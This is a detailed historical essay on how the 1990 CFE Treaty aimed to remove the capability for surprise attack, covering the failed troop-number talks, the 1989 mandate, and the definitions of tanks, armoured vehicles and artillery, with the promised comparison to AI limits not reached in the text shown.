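# The CFE Treaty's goal of removing the capability for surprise attack, and whether AI limits could work the same way

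## The military balance in Europe and the failed talks on troop numbers, 1973 to 1986

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) capped the tanks, artillery and three other kinds of weapon that NATO and Warsaw Pact members could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its negotiators wanted to remove each alliance's capability for surprise attack while leaving it able to defend itself. Can a treaty limit the ability to launch a surprise attack without limiting the ability to defend, and could an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) do the same?

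### The attack that NATO feared

In the 1980s NATO joined the United States and Canada to fourteen European states. The Warsaw Pact joined the Soviet Union to six East European allies. Their armies met along the border between West and East Germany, where both superpowers kept large forces on their allies' soil. According to NATO's *Conventional Arms Control* (1988), half of all the active divisions between the Atlantic and the Urals were Soviet. (A division is a formation of roughly ten thousand soldiers or more, with its own tanks and guns.)

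NATO's planners feared a fast armoured offensive through West Germany. *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, counted seven Soviet tank divisions and seven motorised rifle divisions close to the inner-German border, with 6,500 tanks in total. It judged that this force could attack at short notice, without reinforcement, and take some ground before NATO's units had left their barracks. According to another Heritage paper, *Checking Soviet Armor's Threat to NATO*, Soviet plans then required a quick breakthrough and a rush of armour towards political and military centres before the alliance could coordinate a counterattack or use nuclear weapons.

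NATO's forces were spread thinly along its central front, which ran for about 450 miles. The 1986 paper estimated that an American heavy division could hold 15 miles, so NATO needed 30 divisions in the line. NATO doctrine called for another 15 in reserve. NATO had 26 divisions, plus nine separate brigades and regiments.

Four terms from this debate recur in the treaty's history. A *surprise attack* begins with the units already in place, before the defender has manned its positions. *Large-scale offensive action* is a broader campaign to seize and hold territory, and it usually needs reinforcements from the rear. *Mobilisation* means calling up reservists, filling out half-manned units and moving them forward. *Warning time* is the interval between the first visible preparation for an attack and the attack.

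An attacker has to trade surprise against the size of the attacking force. By Soviet accounts, only about a quarter of the divisions were fully ready in peacetime; another quarter needed a month, and more than half needed several months. Waiting for all of them would have brought overwhelming force to the front, but NATO would have had weeks to notice. An immediate attack would have given almost no warning but involved far fewer divisions.

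Geography eased this trade-off for the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's 1986 paper noted that Soviet reinforcements had as little as 400 miles to travel, while American and Canadian ones had 4,000 or more. The United States could not then meet its own commitment to land six extra divisions in Europe within ten days of mobilising. Warning would also help only if governments acted on it, and the same paper predicted that West European politicians would doubt ambiguous signs and put off mobilising for fear of provoking the other side.

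### Two counts of the same armies

NATO published an estimate of both sides' forces in November 1988. The Pact's defence ministers answered with their own on 30 January 1989. Nash (1989), in *We Say/They Say*, set the two side by side for readers of an American air force magazine:

| | Pact forces, by NATO's count | NATO forces, by NATO's count | Pact forces, by the Pact's count | NATO forces, by the Pact's count |
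|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,876 | 7,130 |
| Helicopters | 3,700 | 2,419 | 2,785 | 5,270 |
| Personnel | 3,090,000 | 2,213,593 | 3,573,100 | 3,660,200 |

NATO's figures give the Pact a lead of about 3 to 1 in both tanks and artillery, the ratio the British defence minister Archie Hamilton reported to Parliament (Hansard, 1988). The Pact's figures give it 1.9 to 1 in tanks and 1.3 to 1 in artillery.

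Much of the gap comes from differences in counting rules. NATO left out land weapons in storage because it had no way to count the Pact's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact's ministers included weapons in depots on both sides, according to the text that Bulgaria circulated as the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 6 février 1989, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1989). NATO counted guns of 100 millimetres and above, while the Pact started at 75, and NATO had many guns between those sizes. The Pact also counted light tanks, which NATO put in another category, and navies, in which the Pact's figures gave NATO 685,000 people and the Pact 338,000. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* concluded that many of the differences arose because each side counted in the way that best supported its case.

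The Pact's ministers argued that land, air and naval forces work together, so only a comparison of all three together is meaningful. By that method they found "rough parity". Hamilton rejected this conclusion in Hansard (1989), but he welcomed the publication and said the two alliances would have to agree on common definitions and counting rules.

Which alliance had more soldiers depended on how they were counted. By NATO's count, the Pact had nearly 900,000 more. The Pact counted the two sides as almost equal, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London put NATO slightly ahead, by 2.34 million to 2.14 million. The Pact had more tanks under any counting rule. The institute counted 53,000 for the Pact and 22,200 for NATO, and the Pact's own total for its tanks was higher than NATO's estimate. NATO's *Statement issued by the North Atlantic Council on Conventional Arms Control*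 (1988) said that the Soviet Union alone had more tanks and artillery than all the other members of the two alliances combined. Tanks were a far better starting point for negotiations than troops, because both sides already admitted that the Pact had more of them.

### Fifteen years of talks about soldiers

The first long negotiation on these armies nevertheless started with troop numbers. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. Their origins were largely political. In Washington, Senator Mike Mansfield was pressing to withdraw American troops from Europe. In 1971 the Senate voted 61 to 36 against his amendment to bring 150,000 of them home, but the pressure continued. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, describes how the talks gave the Nixon administration an argument for delay, which was that the United States should not withdraw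 troops unilaterally when it could trade those cuts for Soviet withdrawals. Moscow wanted a general conference on European security and agreed to the troop talks in order to get it. Brady writes that nobody involved in the preparations expected early or significant cuts.

Before the talks began, Helmut Schmidt, then West Germany's defence minister, had his planning staff and outside experts draw up a plan much closer to the later treaty. It would have cut offensive weapons sharply to prevent a surprise attack, and would also have restricted troop movements outside the reduction zone. Lellouche and Paolini (1989), in *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*, report that the United States rejected the plan. The Americans wanted a quick agreement on the level of stationed troops, to head off Senator Mansfield's efforts to cut American forces in Europe.

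The resulting zone covered West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. France stayed out of the talks, and the Soviet Union kept Hungary out of the zone.

Within weeks of the talks' opening, the two sides had proposed incompatible plans. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops, and 900,000 ground and air troops combined. As a first step, the United States would withdraw 29,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks. The Warsaw Pact proposed equal percentage cuts, about 17 per cent in all, with weapons included and a limit for each country.

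NATO refused equal percentage cuts because they would have preserved the Pact's numerical superiority. Western estimates in 1973 put 925,000 Pact ground troops in the zone against 777,000 for NATO. A cut of 17 per cent on each side would have left about 768,000 against 645,000, which is the same ratio. The Pact answered that parity already existed, so equal cuts were fair and NATO's plan was an attempt to gain an advantage.

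The national limits were aimed at the West German army, the Bundeswehr, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the zone. Under a purely collective ceiling, it could have grown whenever Britain or Belgium sent soldiers home. NATO wanted its members to be able to make up for each other's cuts, which national limits would have prevented. In 1979 Schmidt, by then chancellor, suggested a compromise under which no country would provide more than half of its alliance's forces in the zone. The Pact proposed a version of it the next year.

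A dispute over the number of Pact soldiers blocked agreement for most of the period. In June 1976 the Pact declared its own figures for the first time. According to Brady, these were 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 in the air forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology* gives 815,000 ground troops, but only the lower number adds up to the declared total of 987,300. NATO estimated that the Pact had 956,000 ground troops.

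Brady suggests that the two sides may have been counting different people. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did work that normally belonged to ground forces, whatever they wore. (The Pact's ministers similarly left military construction workers, who carried no weapons, out of their 1989 figures.) NATO asked for figures division by division to settle the matter, and the Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Pact forces were organised.

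Under a common ceiling, this dispute over definitions affected how many troops each side would have to withdraw. To reach 700,000 ground troops, the Pact would have had to remove 105,000 by its own count and some 260,000 by NATO's. The Pact accepted the principle of equal ceilings in June 1978, but this changed little because it required NATO to accept the Pact's data. New figures in 1980 showed the same gap of about 150,000 between the two counts.

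The proposed withdrawals then shrank. In December 1979 NATO suggested that the United States withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. In December 1985 it reduced these figures to 5,000 and 11,500 and dropped its demand that the two sides first agree on the numbers. In exchange it wanted data on the remaining forces down to battalion level and 30 inspections a year. The Soviet delegation rejected these terms as exorbitant in February 1986 and, according to Lellouche and Paolini, said that fuller verification would have to wait until NATO agreed to include weapons in the first stage. That year both alliances began to look for a new forum. The Vienna talks continued until February 1989 but produced no agreed troop withdrawals in more than 450 sessions.

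### Why a ceiling on troops was the wrong limit

Counting soldiers had one advantage, because one soldier is roughly comparable to another, while tanks and aircraft differ widely in quality. But soldiers are very hard to count from outside, and their numbers in the zone changed constantly. The Soviet Union announced the withdrawal of 20,000 men in 1980, and the United States added more than 40,000 in the following years. The Heritage Foundation's 1986 paper reports that American intelligence agencies argued against a manpower standard in the early 1970s because they considered it the hardest to monitor. When NATO settled its position for the new talks in December 1988, it left out troop cuts, and American officials gave the same reason in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Plan Called 1st Step*.

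Even a perfect count of troops would not have dealt with the threat, because a tank driver and a cook count equally toward a manpower limit. NATO's 1985 offer did not require the departing Soviet soldiers to take any weapons with them, or even to come from combat units. The Soviet Union could have complied in full and kept all 6,500 tanks near the border, with the withdrawn soldiers a few hundred miles away. Brady records a sharper criticism, that a common ceiling at any level put NATO at a disadvantage in a war of manoeuvre, because Soviet forces could reinforce and concentrate much faster.

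A paper for the Atlantic Council, reprinted in *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), a collection from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, said, "First line forces no longer equip their men: they man their equipment." It suggested counting the equipment that could carry an invasion into the opponent's territory and reach the fighting within 10 to 30 days. It also warned that negotiators would tend to class weapons that serve both attack and defence as aggressive, and so might weaken the defender too.

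Neither alliance consistently advocated limits on weapons. The Warsaw Pact asked for them from the first day, but in a form that would have preserved its lead. In 1973 NATO wanted 1,700 Soviet tanks removed and offered none of its own. It added nuclear warheads, aircraft and missile launchers to the proposed deal in 1975, but by 1979 it had postponed the question of weapons altogether. The Heritage Foundation was right about what the talks should count, but it wrongly thought Moscow would almost certainly never give up its superiority. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut 10,000 tanks without waiting for a treaty.

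By then the idea of common security had gained ground in both alliances. The term, popularised in 1982 by a commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, means that neither side is safe while the other fears attack. An army built to advance quickly alarms its neighbour even if its owner means only to defend. The neighbour arms in response, and in a crisis each has a reason to move first. If that is right, a state gains security by giving up some of its means of attack, provided that the other side does the same and both can still defend themselves. The Pact's ministers endorsed this aim in their statement of January 1989. They wanted forces small enough to rule out a surprise attack but sufficient for a reliable defence, and the two alliances wrote the same aim into the mandate for new talks that month. NATO had set itself much the same goal in March 1988, but it held that only the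 Pact was capable of a surprise attack, so the East would have to make by far the larger cuts.

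## Agreeing on the goal: the mandate of January 1989

### The Warsaw Pact's offer of 1986

In a speech in East Berlin on 18 April 1986, Gorbachev proposed cutting land and tactical air forces across all of Europe. In Budapest on 11 June, the Warsaw Pact's leaders issued a fuller version, which became known as the Budapest Appeal. *West unsure of what to make of pact offer* (1986), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, quoted a State Department spokesman who saw the appeal as an elaboration of Gorbachev's April remarks.

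A Hungarian diplomat, Endreffy (1986), circulated the text at the United Nations in *Lettre datée du 11 juin 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général*. The Pact wanted to extend the talks from central Europe to everything between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance would cut 100,000 to 150,000 soldiers within a year or two. By the early 1990s, the cuts would reach about a quarter of each side's land and tactical air forces, or more than 500,000 soldiers per side. An international committee that included neutral countries would help inspect the reductions, with posts at large railway junctions, airports and ports.

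The Pact's leaders said the cuts should lower the risk of surprise attack. To that end, they proposed an early agreement to reduce tactical aircraft substantially and to thin out the troops along the line between the alliances. They also wanted to cut tactical nuclear weapons with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres. They did not single out tanks or artillery, the weapons in which the Pact led.

Western governments were cautious. Baroness Young, answering for the British government in Hansard (1986), welcomed the Pact's interest but questioned its presumption that the two sides' forces were already equal. If the Pact's forces were larger, equal cuts would have preserved its lead, as they would have in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House complained that the Pact had still not fully answered NATO's latest, more concrete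 offer in those talks.

On 17 February 1987 the sixteen members of NATO and the seven of the Pact began almost two years of consultations in Vienna on the terms of a new negotiation. They met alongside the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a 35-state diplomatic process that also included neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland.

### Why NATO singled out tanks and artillery

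NATO's leaders set out three objectives at a summit in Brussels in March 1988, and the mandate later repeated them almost word for word. The leaders worried most about the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, because an aggressor could use it to seize territory. NATO said this capability depended above all on stationing fast-moving units with heavy firepower close to the front. Tanks and artillery were among the most decisive parts of such a force. Troop numbers also mattered, but they were an imprecise guide to offensive capability.

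The leaders wanted to negotiate how much each side would keep, rather than how much it would remove. Equal ceilings would force the Pact to give up tens of thousands of weapons while NATO gave up far fewer. They avoided naming a ratio. Some American studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would have to remove five to eight times as many tanks as the West, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NATO communiqué targets conventional arms cuts and goal of 'stability'*, and a demand of that size might have been hard to sell to Western voters. The statement dwelt on stability, the newspaper explained, because NATO's governments feared that their publics would welcome any arms cut as a step towards peace, even one that left the Soviet Union able to attack by surprise.

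The Pact's foreign ministers met in Sofia at the end of the same month. Their communiqué, passed on in *Letter dated 5 April 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Bulgaria* (Tellalov, 1988), abandoned equal cuts and proposed that whichever side was ahead in a type of weapon should reduce it. The ministers also wanted to concentrate on the weapons that gave armed forces their "offensive power". This was close to NATO's position, except that the ministers included tactical nuclear weapons.

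Each alliance tended to identify the weapons the other had more of as the means of attack. American and Soviet specialists compared their views in Moscow in September 1988, and *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reduction in Europe* (1989) records the discussion. Soviet officials said NATO had 1,400 more strike aircraft than the Warsaw Pact, and Moscow had offered to give up 20,000 tanks if NATO gave up those planes. The Americans replied that NATO's lead disappeared if the count included the Pact's interceptors, which are fighters built to shoot down other aircraft. At a second Moscow conference, in October, Soviet participants pointed out that tactical aircraft had been essential to the German Blitzkrieg. This was a fair point about how armoured offensives work, though it also served Soviet interests.

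### Gorbachev's speech of 7 December 1988

Gorbachev then promised unilateral cuts in the *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session* (1988). He said the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 people within two years and cut 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. As late as that summer, the Soviet leadership had planned to make the 500,000-person cut only as part of mutual reductions, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

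Gorbachev's promises about particular units bore more directly on surprise attack. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. In all, 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, along with assault landing units and the units that carried an attacking army across rivers. The Soviet divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and take on a structure he called "unambiguously defensive".

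River-crossing units are an example of an *attack-enabling component*, a part of a force that an attack cannot do without and defence needs less. An army advancing through West Germany would have had to cross several large rivers after the defenders had blown up the bridges. The defenders could use the same rivers as obstacles. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, suggested that the promise to withdraw these units and the landing troops might be the most important one, because they seemed to NATO particularly suited to attack.

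The US National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) reported that up to 2,800 tanks, three tank divisions, four air assault units and two assault crossing units had left Eastern Europe by 1 September 1989. The council considered the withdrawal real, but found that most of the artillery and troop carriers from the departing divisions had gone to the divisions that remained. Some equipment from the crossing battalions apparently stayed in East Germany too. Each remaining division lost two tank battalions, while its artillery battalions grew from 18 guns to 24. The council expected the remaining force to be smaller and better suited to defence, but "still capable of smaller scale offensive operations".

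Gorbachev had several reasons for giving up weapons that his generals valued. His chief negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, said in a 1994 interview that the Soviet Union needed time and money to repair its economy, and that it could not improve relations with the West while the West feared its army. In FAS's *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, he says that among the leaders in Moscow only the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, really supported the treaty, and that almost all the others objected to losing an "overwhelming military advantage". Their objection is good evidence that Soviet leaders did not privately believe the Pact's claim of rough parity, which its defence ministers repeated in January 1989.

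The cuts still left the Pact well ahead. William Waldegrave, a British minister, told Parliament that its lead in tanks and artillery would be about 2.5 to 1, down from about 3 to 1 (Hansard, 1988).

### NATO's reply two days later

NATO's foreign ministers welcomed the speech on 9 December and published the outline of their own proposal. They argued that the main threat to stability came from weapons that could seize and hold territory, and named tanks, artillery and armoured troop carriers. This criterion kept attention on land weapons, since aircraft cannot occupy territory.

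Their statement contained three kinds of limit, each meant to close a gap left by the others. NATO proposed that the two alliances together have no more than about 40,000 tanks in Europe. That limit alone would have let one country own most of them, so NATO also proposed that no country hold more than a fixed share, such as 30 per cent, or about 12,000 tanks. The intelligence council counted some 44,000 Soviet tanks west of the Urals at the start of 1989, so Gorbachev's cut of 10,000 would have left the Soviet Union with nearly three times NATO's proposed limit for one country.

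A country could also obey both of those rules and still keep its whole allowance on an ally's soil, next to the border. NATO therefore wanted separate limits on forces stationed abroad. It considered such forces especially relevant to surprise attack if they belonged to active combat units. This was awkward for NATO because the limits would apply to American and other allied troops in West Germany as well as Soviet troops in Eastern Europe. In March its leaders had insisted that the two could not be equated, since the allied troops were there with the consent of a free country. The ministers accepted this and said their proposal would cover the whole of Europe.

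### The three objectives

The 23 states initialled the mandate in Vienna on 10 January 1989. It appears as an annex to the CSCE's *Concluding Document of the Vienna Meeting 1986* (1989) and gives the negotiation three objectives:

- a stable and secure balance between the two sides' conventional forces, at a lower level than before;
- an end to disparities "prejudicial to stability and security";
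- the elimination, "as a matter of priority", of the capability for surprise attack and for large-scale offensive action.

These objectives differ. Two armies of equal size may each still be able to overrun the other by striking first. A balance at lower levels may even make this easier, because a defender with fewer units has more trouble covering a long front. Some Western strategists made this argument at the time of the Moscow seminar, saying that NATO's ground forces should not shrink at all, however much the Pact cut, because the border stayed the same length. The mandate gave priority to removing the capability for attack, but the measures it suggested, including reductions, redeployments and equal ceilings, could serve any of the objectives.

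"Each and every participant" undertook to contribute to the goal. NATO had always maintained that it had no capability for surprise attack, but its members now accepted a duty to help eliminate such capabilities. The Pact agreed to eliminate disparities, which in practice meant removing more weapons than NATO. The states also agreed to proceed step by step, so that no country's security suffered at any stage.

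### What the negotiation would cover

The mandate covered conventional armed forces based on land between the Atlantic and the Urals, and expressly included their "armaments and equipment". That settled the argument from the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks over whether to include weapons. The negotiators were to concentrate "initially" on the forces "directly related" to the objectives. The mandate didn't list those forces, so NATO could read the phrase as meaning tanks and artillery, and the Pact could read it as including strike aircraft. The word "initially" also allowed the negotiators to take up other forces later.

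Many guns could fire nuclear as well as conventional shells, and many aircraft could carry either kind of bomb. A separate clause of the mandate barred negotiators from excluding a conventional weapon because it had another capability, or from putting such weapons in a category of their own. A howitzer that could fire nuclear shells would therefore count like any other howitzer. In Sofia the Pact's ministers had asked for much the same thing, proposing that the talks cover dual-purpose weapons "without their nuclear component". The ban on a separate category also suited NATO, because it made singling out NATO's means of delivering nuclear weapons in the talks harder.

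The clause did not address the other kind of double use, which mattered more for the goal. An army can use the same tanks to invade or to counterattack an invader, and the mandate provided no way to treat these uses differently.

The limits would apply across the whole area but could vary by region, to correct local imbalances and "in a way which precludes circumvention". A limit that covered only central Europe would have allowed the Soviet Union to move its tanks a few hundred miles east and bring them back in a crisis. The wider area made that journey longer, but the Soviet Union could still keep tanks outside it, beyond the Urals. In 1989 the intelligence council already had evidence that Moscow planned to store many of the tanks from its unilateral cuts beyond the Urals. The territory of the United States and Canada also lay outside the area, as did part of south-eastern Turkey.

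The 23 states accepted on-site inspections "as a matter of right". They put off deciding what data to exchange, and in what order, until the negotiation. Participants in the Moscow seminar had wanted the data exchanged beforehand, so that a dispute over numbers would not block the talks again.

### What it left out, and who wanted it left out

NATO relied on nuclear weapons to deter even a conventional attack, by threatening to escalate any war it was losing. At their March 1988 summit, its leaders declared that equal conventional forces would not remove this need and that they would not let their nuclear deterrent be weakened. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that Britain wanted to explicitly exclude nuclear weapons from the talks, while West Germany, where many of the short-range weapons would have exploded, wanted to include them. The summit statement left the question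 open. The Warsaw Pact had wanted to include tactical nuclear weapons since Budapest. At Sofia it settled for separate talks, on condition that the West did not put them off indefinitely.

**Naval forces.** NATO also wanted navies excluded. Many of its reinforcements had to cross the Atlantic, so limits at sea could have weakened its defence more than the Pact's. The Soviets wanted navies included because aircraft carriers and sea-launched cruise missiles could strike targets on land and support an offensive in Europe from the sea. Soviet military advisers told the Americans in Moscow that they had already set the problem aside once, in talks on confidence-building, and that some forum now had to deal with it. No forum did in 1989. According to FAS's *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, Soviet negotiators later cited NATO's carrier aircraft when they tried to keep their own land-based naval planes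 outside the limits.

The two sides disagreed less about **chemical weapons**. Governments were already negotiating a worldwide ban in Geneva, which the Pact had hoped to complete in 1988. That is the most likely reason for leaving chemical weapons out, although the mandate contains no explanation.

Combat aircraft are not on this list, but the mandate did not exempt them. NATO had been expected to keep them out of at least the first phase of reductions.

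### A goal without a test

The mandate names a capability but gives no way to tell when a country has lost it. Inspectors can check a ceiling by counting tanks, but whether an attack would succeed also depends on where the tanks are, how soon they can move and how much warning the defender gets. NATO had come closer to a test in March 1988, when it aimed for a situation in which such an attack was no longer "a feasible option". Military staffs could at least have tried to estimate whether an attack was feasible, but the mandate left the phrase out.

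A test of offensive capability would have needed a time limit, and the two sides worried about different periods. Soviet analysts at the Moscow seminar thought neither alliance would start a war it could not win within a few weeks, and their computer models covered only the first two weeks. The Americans reported a Western fear that the Pact could mobilise faster than NATO over the first 50 days. A Soviet force too weak to win in two weeks might still have won after calling up its reserves. The mandate covered both fears by naming both surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, but it set no period for either and did not define "large-scale".

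The specialists could not agree on which weapons were offensive, even within one delegation. Some of the Soviet analysts wanted to exempt interceptors because they protected the defender. Others answered that interceptors could escort a bombing raid or be converted for limited ground attack. The seminar participants also disagreed about combat helicopters, which were useful for stopping tanks as well as for attacking. Alexei Arbatov, a co-leader of the Soviet group, concluded that the two sides still needed a more precise and shared understanding of the difference between offence and defence, which the mandate did not provide four months later.

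In practice, the goal would count as met once all 23 states were willing to sign, because every decision required consensus and a single objection could block any set of limits. When the talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, the two sides still disagreed about aircraft, navies and tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East-West Conventional Arms Talks Start*. Grinevsky thought the problems were surmountable and hoped for a first agreement by the early 1990s.

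## Choosing which weapons to limit, March 1989 to November 1990

### The opening proposals

NATO opened the talks on 9 March 1989 by proposing that each alliance keep no more than 20,000 tanks, 16,500 artillery pieces and 28,000 armoured troop carriers. The Los Angeles Times reported from Vienna that the last figure was 23,000, but the FAS chronology and the White House's *Fact Sheet on the Proposal to Reduce Conventional Forces in Europe* (1989) both give 28,000. The Warsaw Pact also named 28,000 when it accepted NATO's level in May, so the newspaper's figure was probably a mistake. As Archie Hamilton told Parliament (Hansard, 1989), the troop carriers included both plain personnel carriers and infantry fighting vehicles, which also have a cannon.

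NATO left soldiers and aircraft off its list. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Offer May Speed Conventional Arms Pact* pointed out that the plan would still have reduced troop numbers, because the crews of the withdrawn tanks and guns would have left with them.

The Pact's list had the same three weapons plus aircraft, helicopters and soldiers. The Pact proposed that both alliances come down to equal ceilings by 1994, set 10 to 15 per cent below the level of whichever side had less. They would cut another quarter by 1997, or about 500,000 soldiers each, and their forces would be strictly defensive by 2000. Grinevsky gave no figures for the ceilings. Both alliances now wanted equal ceilings, so they disagreed mainly about what the ceilings should cover.

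### Aircraft, helicopters and soldiers join the list

On 23 May, at a closed meeting in Vienna, the Soviet delegation gave figures for the Pact's plan. It accepted NATO's ceilings of 20,000 tanks and 28,000 armoured carriers, along with limits on what any one country could hold in Europe or station abroad. Soviet officials had until then denounced the limits on individual countries as unfairly harsh. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Proposes Big Cuts in Its Conventional Forces*, the Soviet Union would have to remove 17,580 tanks and about 27,000 armoured carriers on top of the cuts Gorbachev had promised in December. A State Department official called the concession "really astonishing".

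The offer would also have limited each side to 1.35 million troops, 1,700 helicopters and 1,500 aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that the aircraft limit applied only to "combat strike aircraft", so it left out interceptors. It would have limited the kind of plane that NATO had more of, according to Pact statistics that the United Nations had circulated in February.

NATO had opposed any limit on aircraft, but the American president, George Bush, reversed that position at a summit in Brussels six days later. Bush (1989), in *Remarks Announcing a Conventional Arms Control Initiative*, proposed that each side reduce its helicopters and all its land-based combat aircraft to 15 per cent below NATO's current level. He also proposed a ceiling of about 275,000 each for American and Soviet troops stationed in Europe outside their own countries. Bush said he had made the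 decision twelve days earlier, before the Soviet figures arrived. The proposal met the Pact's demand to include aircraft, but it required much larger cuts from the Pact than from NATO. By NATO's estimate, the Pact would lose almost 60 per cent of its combat aircraft.

NATO presented the details on 13 July, two months ahead of schedule. The table compares the limits each alliance proposed for both sides with those in the final treaty.

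| Limit for each alliance | NATO, March 1989 | Warsaw Pact, May 1989 | NATO, July 1989 | Treaty, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Armoured vehicles | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 |
| Artillery | 16,500 | 24,000 | 16,500 to 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | none | 1,500 (strike aircraft only) | 5,700 | 6,800 |
| Helicopters | none | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,000 (attack helicopters only) |
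| Troops | none | 1,350,000 | 275,000 (American and Soviet troops abroad only) | none |

The tank ceiling never changed after March 1989. The artillery ceiling depended on which guns counted, so NATO gave only a range in July.

Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, one fewer than had begun the talks, because Germany had united in October. The final column comes from the treaty's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists. Its figures are the *group ceilings*, the most that each alliance could hold in the *area of application*, the members' land territory between the Atlantic and the Urals. The five kinds of weapon they limited became known as *treaty-limited equipment*.

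The preamble also gives totals for both alliances together, such as 40,000 tanks, but only as an objective. The negotiators had first meant to make these totals binding. If they had, one extra tank anywhere in Europe could have put all 22 states, including the United States, in breach of the treaty.

### Deciding what counts as a tank

The ceilings would have meant little without agreed definitions, because a country could have kept extra weapons under another name. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) to the Senate describes the definitions of tanks and artillery as having three parts. The first is a general description of what the weapon can do, and it takes precedence over the others. The second sets technical thresholds for which existing models count, and the third covers future models. The states also exchanged lists, technical data and photographs of their existing types.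 FAS counts more than 240 limited types, including 24 kinds of tank and over 100 kinds of artillery.

Tanks can cross open country under fire and destroy other armoured vehicles, which made them the main weapon of the breakthrough that NATO feared. The treaty defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees. The weight excludes fuel, ammunition and removable armour, so a country could not take a tank out of the category by removing them.

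The weight threshold determined which light tanks the treaty would cover. In July 1989 Grinevsky complained that NATO had left out tanks under 26 tons, and argued that new technology could make them as effective as the main battle tanks of the day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Welcome NATO Proposals to Cut Forces*. NATO moved closer to his position in February 1990. William Waldegrave told Parliament, in Hansard's *NATO arms definitions* (1990), that the alliance now proposed a threshold of 13 tonnes for tracked tanks and 20 for wheeled ones. It also suggested a separate limit of 1,500 on lighter vehicles with similar guns.

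The final threshold of 16.5 tonnes was higher than NATO's offer, but the treaty kept the separate limit. It classed a vehicle of at least 6 tonnes with a 75-millimetre gun as a "heavy armament combat vehicle" if it fit no other category, and allowed each alliance only 1,500 of these. A country that built tanks just under the threshold would therefore have faced a much lower limit on them.

Countries could also have avoided the definition of a tank by building wheeled vehicles. Italy was developing the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle with a tank's gun, and the negotiators agreed to count it as a tank once it entered service. They applied the same rule to any future wheeled vehicle that met the other criteria for a tank.

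The general description was meant to deal with less predictable changes. For example, a country might build a vehicle whose gun was smaller than 75 millimetres but more powerful than existing tank guns. The member states could then decide that it was a tank and change the thresholds. They would have to do so in the Joint Consultative Group, which includes all of them and acts only by consensus, so the country that built the vehicle could block the decision.

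### Armoured vehicles, artillery and helicopters

Tanks that outrun their infantry are vulnerable to soldiers with anti-tank weapons, and they cannot hold a town by themselves. Armoured vehicles let the infantry keep up. The negotiators coined the term *armoured combat vehicle* for a category with three parts:

- armoured personnel carriers, which transport an infantry squad and normally have a weapon of less than 20 millimetres;
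- armoured infantry fighting vehicles, which transport a squad but also have a cannon of at least 20 millimetres, and normally let the soldiers fire from inside;
- heavy armament combat vehicles, the lighter vehicles with large guns.

Each alliance could have 30,000 of these vehicles, but no more than 18,000 could belong to the two more heavily armed types, so an alliance at its ceiling would have at least 12,000 plain carriers. According to the State Department's commentary, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, the extra limit was meant to reduce "the offensive potential of mechanized formations". The negotiators set a separate limit on the more offensive types in this category, which they did not do for tanks or, in the end, for aircraft.

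Armies also use the body of a personnel carrier for other purposes, such as command posts. FAS counts 21 such "look-alikes" of one American carrier, the M-113. The treaty did not limit look-alikes if they were built so that they could not carry an infantry squad and had no gun of 20 millimetres or more. Countries still had to report them, which gave inspectors a list of the vehicles they might confuse with limited ones. Countries did not have to report armoured ambulances.

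Artillery fires at targets its crew often cannot see. In an attack, it keeps defenders under cover and destroys their guns while tanks and infantry approach. The treaty covers guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 100 millimetres, the threshold NATO had used in 1988. The final ceiling of 20,000 was close to the midpoint between the two sides' proposals.

One Soviet 100-millimetre anti-tank gun could also fire at distant, unseen targets, but the negotiators left it out of the limits because it was inaccurate when used that way. To prevent anyone from exploiting this exception, they agreed that future anti-tank and anti-aircraft guns would count if they could serve effectively as artillery.

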